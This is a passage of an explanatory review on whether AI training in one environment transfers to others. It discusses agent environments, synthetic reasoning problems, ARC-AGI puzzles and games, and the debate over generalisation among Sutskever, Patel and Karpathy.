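| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Success rates more than doubled in every practised environment except WebShop, where they rose by three-quarters, but fell in all 12 combinations where the training and test environments differed. Practising household tasks nearly halved the success rate on laboratory tasks, even though both involve similar actions. Testing only in the training environment would have missed these declines.

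What a model loses also depends on its earlier training. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that had no fine-tuning and only brief reinforcement learning in the shop. After training on Sokoban, this model's success in the shop fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, whereas the fine-tuned model's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. Fine-tuning had protected the shopping skill, but it had not covered Sokoban, and there the fine-tuned model lost more. Training in the shop cut its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0% and left the other model's almost unchanged (12.5% to 12.8%). A check for lost abilities should therefore include some that recent training did not cover.

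Liu and colleagues reduced the losses by adding irrelevant details to what the agent reads. An agent asked to slice an apple might also read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor shows a shopping page. The goal, the possible actions and the rewards stay the same. They did this in half of the attempts and suggest increasing the amount until the agent's results in the training environment start to get worse.

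They tried this remedy in three of the four environments. Across the nine combinations of training and test environment, the fine-tuned model's average success was 22.5% before reinforcement learning, 17.5% after ordinary training and 19.7% after training with the added details, so the remedy recovered a little under half of the loss. The best result came from training in the shop, which raised success at household tasks from 21.9% to 25.8%. The other model recovered a similar share of its loss overall, but its Sokoban scores got slightly worse with the added details.

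### Gains that mostly stay within a field

Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, studied transfer in a model that answers questions about images. For each test question, the model invents similar questions with answers, generates an image to match each answer, and checks that the two agree. It then fine-tunes on these examples. The model sees the test questions but not their answers. This kind of preparation can be useful when the questions are known in advance.

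To test whether this preparation helps with other benchmarks, Kaya and colleagues fine-tuned 14 copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, each for a different benchmark, and tried each copy on others, 50 pairs in all. Half the pairs were in the same field, such as two sets of questions about photographs, and half were in different fields, such as photographs and business documents. They used the same 14 copies for both halves, so a difference between the halves can't come from one group of copies having better training examples.

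| Benchmark that the model prepared for | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The test benchmark itself | 6.4% |
| Another benchmark in the same field | 4.3% |
| A benchmark in a different field | 0.5% |

These gains are relative to the starting score, so a rise from 50% to 52% is a 4% gain. About two-thirds of the benefit carried over to other tasks in the same field, and almost none carried over to other fields.

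Individual results varied widely around the averages. Preparing for the English version of one test was as good as preparing for the Chinese version. But preparing for VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about photographs, lowered the score on that Chinese test by 10.4% and the score on questions about infographics by 4.8%. Scores on OK-VQA rose by between 9.6% and 36.0%, whichever benchmark the model had prepared for. Since such different kinds of practice all helped, part of the gain may come from giving answers in the expected form, and Kaya and colleagues had no format-only control to rule this out.

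Language models trained by reinforcement learning show a similar unevenness. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares specialist models in four fields, using mathematical bounds on their accuracy instead of the accuracy itself. In nine of 12 pairs, training in one field improved the bound in another. Training on mathematics improved the bound in every other field, including by 25.9 points in general reasoning. Training in the other fields left the bound for mathematics unchanged or lowered it, and training on database queries lowered it by 4.0 points. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about transfer depending on which fields they chose for training and testing.

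*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also found that transfer varies sharply with the field practised, and it uses this variation to choose what to practise. The usual methods pick the field in which the model is learning fastest, but practice in that field may not improve the others. The proposed method also estimates whether a training step in one field would improve the others, by comparing the directions in which training on each field moves the model's parameters. Chen, He and Zhao used the same kind of comparison to study unlearnable problems.

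### Practice on invented people that helped with real questions

Kabra and colleagues found much better transfer in their work on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a row. To name the nephew of a friend of the person who likes birdwatching, for example, a model has to find the birdwatcher, then the friend, then the nephew. Programs generated the training questions and answers, so they cost almost nothing and no language model was needed to check them.

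Kabra and colleagues used four kinds of synthetic problem: questions about small worlds of 25 invented people, questions about family trees, knights-and-knaves puzzles, and school arithmetic with up to 20 steps. They trained each model on 10,000 problems of one kind, twice with different random choices, and tested it on five sets of real questions whose answers lie in accompanying passages. All four kinds of training improved the results on all five sets. Training on the invented worlds raised the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 56% to 131% relative to its starting scores. The invented people do not appear in Wikipedia, so the models can't have gained useful facts from the training.

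Arithmetic practice raised Qwen3-0.6B's HotpotQA score from 0.36 to 0.48, while format-only training raised it only to 0.38, so learning the format explains little of the gain. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.67 after arithmetic practice and 0.64 after format-only training, and scores like these have a standard error of about 0.02. Kabra and colleagues conclude that format-only training did not help the Qwen3 models, but most of the larger model's gain from arithmetic practice could come from learning the format.

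Some of the real questions come with the answers to their intermediate steps. As training went on, Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning contained more of these intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final one. The models also improved on invented questions with more steps than any they had trained on. Both results suggest the models had become better at linking facts.

The way a model practises matters as well. Kabra and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on the arithmetic problems with fine-tuning on their worked solutions.

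| Model and training | New arithmetic problems | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before training | 2% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuning | 77% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reinforcement learning | 65% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before training | 14% | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning | 77% | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning | 85% | 0.67 |

Fine-tuning made the smaller model better at arithmetic than reinforcement learning did, but worse at the real questions. Another team saw the same pattern. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), Qwen3-4B practised finding counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 83% to 88% after reinforcement learning but was 82% after fine-tuning alone, averaged over four training runs. The model already gave its GSM8K answers in the right format, so the gain can't have come from learning the format.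 It may have come from better recall, since some Qwen models had improved on familiar mathematics benchmarks even when trained with random rewards.

Kabra and colleagues tested only multi-hop questions, and the counterexample experiment tested only mathematical reasoning. Neither checked whether the models had lost any abilities.

### Practice on a simulated support desk

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026) reports the largest test of transfer from a single environment. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, who wrote it, work at Surge AI, one of the environment suppliers that Barber and Denain listed, so the company benefits commercially if such training transfers. CoreCraft simulates the customer support desk of an online shop for computer parts. It holds more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, which an agent can search or change with 23 tools. A typical task is to check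 whether the parts in an order fit together, suggest a replacement and work out the new price.

Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, in a single pass through 1,000 tasks. Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task, and a language model judged which of them GLM 4.6's final answer met. The reward was the share of criteria met. After training, GLM 4.6 met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 new tasks, up from 25.4%. It also improved on four outside tests.

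| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple (choosing and filling in one command) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel (several commands at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service for a shop) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 kinds of software) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting. Its 108 tasks include grading coursework and managing servers, which have little to do with computer parts. It scores an agent by running checks on the outcome, so a trick the model had learned for scoring well with CoreCraft's judge would be unlikely to help. Mehta and colleagues ran the test three times, and the number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so it became more reliable as well as more often right.

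The evidence about what caused the transfer is thin. Mehta and colleagues trained one model once, with no format-only copy and no copy trained in a simpler environment. All the outside tests involve tools or customer service, so they don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics or writing. Mehta and colleagues say the transfer is consistent with the environment's quality, diversity and realism. In *Corecraft*, a workshop abstract on the same work, Mehta (2026) goes further and attributes the transfer to the environment's design. Only a comparison with a worse environment could support that claim, and the team lists one as future work.

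### What separates the cases

These experiments differ in model size, training method and tests, so no single factor explains all the results. Four differences probably matter.

The first thing to check is whether the training and target tasks share a smaller skill. School arithmetic and questions about Wikipedia cover different subjects, but both require a model to find an intermediate result, remember it and use it in the next step. CoreCraft and Toolathlon both require an agent to look things up, notice when a search is incomplete and check its work. After training, GLM 4.6 took 33 turns per Toolathlon task instead of 28, which is consistent with more thorough searching. A shared subject is a poorer guide, since household practice harmed laboratory work. *MuggleMath* likewise found that school arithmetic did little for competition mathematics, and Sancaktar and colleagues found that programming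 practice had mixed effects on mathematics.

Naming a shared skill after seeing the results is easy, but predicting one is much harder. Mintun and colleagues could calculate their distance for any new distortion before testing it, but nobody has an equally well-tested measure for the skills of language models.

Liu and colleagues propose two other factors, how much planning the training tasks demand and how much information the agent has to process. They measured planning by the average number of steps per attempt, and information by the average length of the descriptions the agent read. The table's last column shows how far the fine-tuned model's success fell, on average, in the other three environments.

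| Trained in | Characters per description | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 points |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 points |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 points |

The two environments that score fairly high on both measures did the least harm. Realism did not help, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a home. But four environments are too few to separate the two factors. Failed attempts also count as the maximum of 50 steps, so the step count partly reflects how bad the model was at each environment to begin with.

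After the standard 150 training steps, success had risen by 61 points in ALFWorld but only 20 in SciWorld, so the SciWorld model may have lost less elsewhere because it had changed less. Liu and colleagues checked this by training for longer. When Sokoban success had risen by 68 points, the average loss elsewhere had grown from 3.7 to 4.7 points. That is still less than ALFWorld's 6.7, so the type of environment seems to matter, but some of the original difference came from the amount of learning.

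The evidence that the amount of information matters is stronger than the evidence for planning, because Liu and colleagues varied the information directly. They added irrelevant details, which gave the agent more to read without changing the task, and this reduced the losses. They did not test longer plans while keeping everything else the same. Real environments such as CoreCraft combine both demands with many kinds of task. That variety may be equally important, since the small transformers needed many different tasks before they learned a general rule.

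The fourth difference is whether the model reasons in words before it acts. Liu and colleagues trained some agents to give their actions directly. After training on household tasks, an agent that acted directly succeeded on 1.0% of shopping tasks, compared with 30.5% for one that reasoned first. After training on laboratory tasks, agents succeeded on 6.2% of household tasks without reasoning and 19.8% with it. However, agents trained on shopping or laboratory tasks did slightly better at Sokoban without reasoning.

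Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent without explicit reasoning learns shortcuts that work only where it practised, whereas writing out the steps keeps it closer to a general method. An agent can score higher in its training environment but generalise less well. When the fine-tuned model trained on Sokoban, its success there rose by 61 points without reasoning and 36 with it, but the version without reasoning did worse in all three other environments.

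## The ARC puzzles as a test built to resist preparation

A transfer test needs target tasks that the developer did not prepare for, and these become harder to find as developers train on more kinds of task. In 2019 François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that he intended to stay new however much a developer practised. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, holds a yearly contest and has released two successors. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games. Developers prepared for all three. By December 2026 a contest entry had scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and a commercial model had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more favourable of two set-ups.

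### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's objection that developers can buy skill at a known task applies to built-in knowledge as well as to data. Given enough examples, a system can do well by finding the one most like the problem in front of it. Given enough expertise, programmers can write the strategy into the software themselves, as the makers of early chess programs did. Either way, the score mostly reflects what the developer supplied. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Without the weights that he attaches to different tasks and courses of training, his measure is the average, over many tasks, of

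(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in training.

To illustrate the formula, suppose Sutskever's two students end up equally good at programming contests, and let hours of practice stand for information. If both began with knowledge equivalent to 100 hours of practice, the denominator is 200 for the student who practised for 100 hours and 10,100 for the one who practised for 10,000, so the formula rates the less practised student about 50 times as intelligent. But Patel asked what that student had been doing beforehand. If it was equivalent to 5,000 hours of contest practice, the student's denominator is 5,100 and the formula rates them only about twice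 as intelligent.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. ARC instead tries to keep priors and experience small and equal for every solver. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that the puzzles assume only core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic, which children typically acquire before the age of four. The only experience the puzzles provide is a handful of examples. This controls what a solver learns during the test, but not what a developer taught the system beforehand.

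### One puzzle and its rule

*Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, a training set from NVIDIA, includes a small puzzle from the original collection. Each number stands for a colour, with 0 for black and 5 for grey. The table shows the input and output of one demonstration, followed by the test.

| Row | Demonstration input | Demonstration output | Test input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 9 2 | 0 0 0 | 4 4 4 | 5 5 5 |
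| Middle | 4 4 4 | 5 5 5 | 3 2 3 | 0 0 0 |
| Bottom | 9 9 9 | 5 5 5 | 8 8 8 | 5 5 5 |

In one ARC puzzle, a row of a single colour turns grey and any other row turns black. A solver usually sees about three demonstrations and gets two attempts at each test input. An attempt is correct only if every cell is right. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns.

Each ARC task has its own rule, so working out a rule about rows doesn't directly help with the next puzzle, which might involve counting shapes or extending a line until it meets an obstacle. ARC has many rules with only a few examples of each, whereas the sorting environment in *RLVE* has unlimited problems that all follow one rule.

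People find the puzzles manageable. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and at least two untrained testers solved each scored puzzle in ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private puzzles for the final contest ranking and another 120 "semi-private" ones, which ARC Prize uses for provisional rankings and for testing commercial models.

### Multiplying the puzzles

Contestants soon found that they could make more training examples anyway. Rotating all of a puzzle's inputs and outputs together produces another valid puzzle. After a quarter turn, the rule above applies to columns instead of rows. Swapping colours throughout also works, so if grey and yellow change places, rows of a single colour turn yellow instead of grey. Eight orientations, counting reflections, and 3,628,800 ways of reassigning ten colours give up to 29 million versions of one puzzle. But all of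 them use the same idea, so a model trained on them learns to disregard direction and colour without learning a new rule.

Training a model on new rules requires new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), by one contest team, describes generating more than 2.3 million ARC-like tasks for a model with only about 200 million parameters. Some of the tasks use symmetry, and others use cellular automata, in which simple rules repeatedly update each cell according to its neighbours. A generator like this combines Chollet's two sources of skill, because it supplies a large amount of data and the data contain whatever kinds of rule its programmers thought of.

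### Training during the test

The most successful contestants also trained their models on each test puzzle. In test-time training, the model fine-tunes on the demonstrations of one puzzle before answering it. Jack Cole and Mohammad Osman, who compete as MindsAI, describe the steps in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025):

1. Remove one demonstration from the puzzle and treat it as the test. The demonstration already includes the answer.
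2. Make many versions of this smaller puzzle by changing the colours, the orientation and the order of the remaining demonstrations.
3. Fine-tune the model briefly on these versions.
4. Have the adjusted model answer the real test input.

A puzzle with three demonstrations can be turned into three smaller puzzles, and showing each in eight orientations makes 24, before any recolouring. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report on that year's contest, describes the outcome as a different variant of the model for each task.

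The ARChitects, who won that contest, gave their settings in *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025). Their models went through the examples of each puzzle 64 times, which took 12 or 51 seconds on one graphics card, depending on the model. Each model then returned to its original parameters before the next puzzle.

The model learns a rule from about three examples, which is real skill acquisition by Chollet's definition. But the ARChitects had first fine-tuned their models for 15 or 98 hours on RE-ARC, a collection of generated examples for the public ARC puzzles. Chollet measures skill relative to the practice used to acquire it, so this fine-tuning counts too, but the contest score is not adjusted for it.

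CompressARC comes closer to learning from the puzzle alone. Its network has just 76,000 parameters, starts from random values, and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. According to Chollet and colleagues, it solved at least 20% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. These figures give a rough idea of what training during the test could achieve by itself in 2025, though CompressARC had some help from symmetries that its designers built into the network.

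### The winning entry of 2025

Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, who competed as NVARC, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Entries run offline on four modest graphics processors and have 12 hours for 240 puzzles, an average of three minutes each. Long reasoning by a large model did not fit within those limits, so the team, according to NVIDIA, did the reasoning before the contest.

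Larger open models wrote about 103,000 new puzzles in stages, starting from separate concepts. Recolouring, rotation and similar changes brought the training set to about 3.2 million, roughly 30 versions of each puzzle. The team fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on these, using an improved version of the ARChitects' method, and trained it further on each test puzzle. They combined its answers with those of a much smaller network based on the Tiny Recursive Model, which improves its answer over repeated passes. The system cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

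NVARC's score shows that a small, cheap model can learn some unfamiliar rules after a great deal of specialised practice. It is less clear how much the synthetic puzzles contributed. The ARChitects, runners-up in 2025, scored 16.53% and listed synthetic data among the ideas that had brought them little progress. They also used a different type of model, so the comparison is inconclusive.

Built-in knowledge can also help considerably. Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. The program searches for short rules, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two methods evidently solve some different puzzles.

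### Overfitting on knowledge

The private test puzzles protect ARC-AGI against ordinary memorisation, but at the end of 2025 the organisers concluded that AI models were overfitting in another way, which ARC Prize (2025) called "overfitting on knowledge". Models that reason at length, they argued, can now handle tasks some distance from anything in their training, provided that they know the field well. The private ARC puzzles closely resemble the public ones, and many models have trained on large amounts of public ARC material. Such a model can solve private puzzles it has never seen, but its score will overstate how well it would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

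Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning included the phrase "Magenta Square on Green", the correct colours for 6 and 3. Since the link between numbers and colours is arbitrary, the model had almost certainly learned it from ARC material. This is good evidence that the model recognised the test, but knowing that 6 is magenta doesn't reveal a puzzle's rule. The organisers said they could not tell how much such knowledge raised scores, or whether developers had included the material on purpose.

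Knowledge overfitting is success on new problems of a familiar kind, the second of the five levels. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require test problems to leak. Readers may mistake this success for a broader ability. Still, a model that infers rules it has not seen before does have a skill, so "overfitting" is perhaps too harsh a word.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, Chollet credited it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier models in the GPT family had lacked, in comments reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024).

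Higher spending and software built around the model also raised scores. ARC Prize found that the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Poetiq's software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program and has the model fix its errors. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq answered the objection that this might not carry over to other work by saying that the puzzle solver is specialised but the larger system behind it is general. ARC scores can't show whether the larger system is general.

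### The contest of 2026

ARC Prize made 2026 the last contest year for ARC-AGI-2. According to its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the aim was to score 85% on the private puzzles within the computing limits. On 4 December, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed that mark. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) report that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. Neither source describes the winning method or its use of synthetic data, though Faisal notes that all the winning solutions are open source.

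*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a better-documented entry, which scored 87.22 on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder took an open model with 176 billion parameters and fitted it onto the contest's four processors by removing parts of the network and storing its numbers less precisely. Several agents work separately on each puzzle, each writing and testing a program that turns input grids into output grids. Another agent then inspects the results and revises the answers. Frieder also trained one of the submitted versions by reinforcement learning, and attributes the result to the combination of many design choices.

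This approach uses the demonstrations to check programs. If a program gives the wrong output for any demonstration, its rule must be wrong, and the agent can try again. A program that passes may still be wrong, because several rules can fit three examples. Many other tasks don't come with such a check, which limits what success on the puzzles implies about them.

Under the contest limits, NVARC could use a model of four billion parameters in 2025, and Frieder could use one 44 times as large a year later. Much of the rise from 24% to 91% therefore probably comes from better general models and better ways of running them. Specialised training alone has also improved. Faisal mentions a 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

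Yi-Chia Chen's score is strong evidence of skill at new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The puzzles were private and the system ran offline on limited hardware, so leaked answers or enormous computing power can't explain the score. The score doesn't measure how well the system would handle a different format.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, uses a different format. An agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of the moves it may make (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to make moves, see what changes and work out what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves the agent needs on each level with the number needed by people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent completed every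 level in no more moves than this human baseline.

The best verified score at launch was 0.51%. At about the same time, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 83.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Models that solved most of the puzzles failed almost completely once the format changed, which looks like a clear case of knowledge overfitting.

However, part of the failure came from the test set-up. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. It also dropped the oldest part of that record once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, the score on the public games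 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, because people can finish all the games but often waste moves.

ARC Prize now reports two results for some models. In its standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a provider's adapter, the model also keeps its internal reasoning between moves and shortens long histories instead of losing them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, and Faisal gives those for the two newer models.

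| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from runs with different settings for how long the model reasons. With the longest reasoning in both set-ups, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the set-up accounts for nearly all of the gap. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to repeat it.

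The standard set-up is meant for comparing models under the same restrictions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads there with 81.2%. But the restrictions may hurt some models more than others, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model copes with losing its reasoning. The adapter score seems more relevant for judging whether an AI system can learn a new game. A person would not have to forget their thoughts after each move, and the adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, gives the model no information about the games.

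Results from other special software deserve more suspicion. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games in July with a system that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions and use it to plan. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 first, repeated every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. The games were public and the repeats could only raise the total, so this result is weak evidence about unseen games. It still suggests that the models could already do much more than their official scores implied.

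### Preparation or adaptation

Preparation is a more plausible explanation for success on the puzzles than on the games. Developers had years to study the puzzle format, generate similar tasks and train on the results, and at least one general model showed knowledge of ARC unprompted. The scored versions of the games are hidden, so ARC Prize argues that agents can't memorise them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of game levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Frieder's system also learns each game without changing the model's parameters. It tries a few moves to test a guess, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor.

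Neither observation rules out preparation, because a developer can also train a model to learn new games. OpenAI could have trained GPT-6 Astra on many generated games with hidden rules, and outsiders don't know whether it did. Such training would teach a general way to use new examples, which is what Kirsch and colleagues' transformer learned from scrambled digits. Preparation and adaptation are therefore compatible explanations, since varied preparation can produce adaptation within the range the training tasks cover. The scores on hidden games are good evidence that this has happened for small grid games.

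The scores are much weaker evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. They measure skill, and ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency during the game, but the denominator of his formula includes everything the system learned earlier. For a commercial model, that means pre-training on an enormous collection of text and an unknown amount of practice on similar tasks. A person who has never played the game also brings a lifetime of experience, and nobody has estimated either total well enough to say which learner is more efficient.

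Models have reached high scores on each version of the test sooner than on the one before. ARC-AGI-1 was about five years old when o3 scored 87.5% on it. Commercial models passed 80% on ARC-AGI-2 about a year after its release, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in under six months. That could mean that models are becoming more general or that developers are getting faster at preparing, and the dates alone don't show which. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Its earliest scores will be the most informative, because developers won't yet have practised on the format, provided that the set-up lets the models keep their reasoning.

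## The disagreement over adding more problems

The doubt over how to interpret the ARC scores applies to adding problems in general. Researchers accept that training a model on one kind of problem makes it better at that kind. They disagree over whether developers can add enough kinds that the model no longer needs new ones, and over how much it would matter if they can't.

### Sutskever: people learn better

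Sutskever's main claim in his interview with Patel was that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He observed that models in late 2025 did very well on hard tests but affected the economy far less than those scores had led him to expect. He gave the example of a model that is asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one, and then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

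He suggested two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, or developers may choose practice problems that resemble the published tests while the models generalise poorly from them. The second explanation depends on poor generalisation as well as the choice of problems, because if models generalised as well as people do, practice on test-like problems would also improve their everyday work.

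People seem to need much less practice than AI models. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, with nobody scoring each attempt. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have done most of the training for sight and movement. He said that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a child that age has seen little beyond the parents' house. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them reliably. He concludes that people start with better knowledge and also have a better way of learning.

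That inference is plausible but uncertain, because new skills can reuse old abilities. Programming draws on language and planning, which evolution had much longer to improve. Sutskever also said he has opinions about which principle of learning is missing but can't discuss them, so outsiders can judge only his claim that one is missing.

Sutskever discussed one partial remedy, a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, but in ordinary reinforcement learning a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a verifier scores the result. Sutskever expects value functions to reduce the computing needed, but he thinks training could reach the same results more slowly without them, so they would not close the gap with people. His goal is something like a very able 15-year-old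 who knows little but can learn any job, rather than a model that already knows every job.

### Patel: skills trained in advance

Patel drew a sharper conclusion a month later, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025). Developers were paying suppliers for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something like the ability to automate 95% of office jobs, is not close. People don't rehearse every program they might need. He took the developers' spending as a sign that they, too, expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

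One of Patel's examples is a biologist who had been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem that would be easy to train for. Patel argues that the training would never be worth the trouble, because that laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the next small task will be different, and a person can learn each one from a colleague's comments.

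It may still be cheaper to train a skill once than to have every customer teach it, and Patel accepts this for common tools. Suppose one set of environments costs $1 million to build and train on, and teaching the same skill on the job costs $100 per customer. Training in advance is then cheaper above 10,000 customers. Web browsing easily passes that mark, but a skill specific to one laboratory's slides never will. Patel thinks people underestimate how many of the skills in most jobs are that specific.

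He also disputes the view that developers only need to train an AI researcher and that millions of copies of it could then work out how to make machines learn as people do. He finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. He adds that a developer close to automating AI research would not need to teach a model to make PowerPoint slides.

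Training skills in advance can be worthwhile even if AGI is near, contrary to Patel's argument. A company that expects human-like learners in five years still has reason to buy Excel environments, because it has products to sell this year. Learning on the job also comes in degrees. Patel himself expects gradual progress, with human-level ability taking another five to ten years, and skills trained in advance would be useful throughout that time. Models can already learn a good deal within one session, as the ARC-AGI-3 games show.

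It is harder for models to keep what they learn. In September, Patel (2026) talked to John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that models lose general abilities they learned earlier after hundreds of small rounds of fine-tuning for one company or task. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters less, so it preserves more but adds little new knowledge.

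Patel took part of his 2025 argument from Millidge. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge claimed that better data accounts for a large share of what people call algorithmic progress. Apart from the switch to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and the training stage just before it, both of which depend on their datasets, he could name only minor improvements in method. A small experiment on Patel's site, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports the claim for pre-training. It combined model recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. If Millidge is right, models have improved mainly because of better data. That fits Patel's view, but such improvement can continue for as long as someone pays for the data.

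### Karpathy: practice next to the tests

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) explains why test scores can rise without a matching rise in general ability. He argues that benchmarks are among the easiest tasks to train for, because they need automatic marking and any task with automatic marking can also serve as a training environment. He describes teams building environments close to the benchmarks, so that a model's ability rises steeply around them and stays uneven elsewhere. "Training on the test set is a new art form," he wrote, and he asked what it would look like to beat every benchmark without reaching AGI.

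Karpathy's charge resembles ARC Prize's "overfitting on knowledge", but it covers every benchmark that is marked automatically. If he is right, models should lag on work that nobody can mark automatically. The finding that training with a verifier brought only limited gains in open-ended chat gives this some support. Karpathy reports no measurements of his own.

He is less pessimistic than Patel about what the training achieves. He credits it with most of the progress of 2025 and says that models trained this way developed useful strategies, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. He also notes that human intelligence is uneven, in a different way. An uneven profile is therefore not enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence. He suspects that the large developers will produce something like a capable college graduate, and that other companies will turn it into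 a specialist using private data and feedback. That would meet part of Patel's objection, since those companies would supply the knowledge specific to each trade.

### Mechanize: thousands of environments

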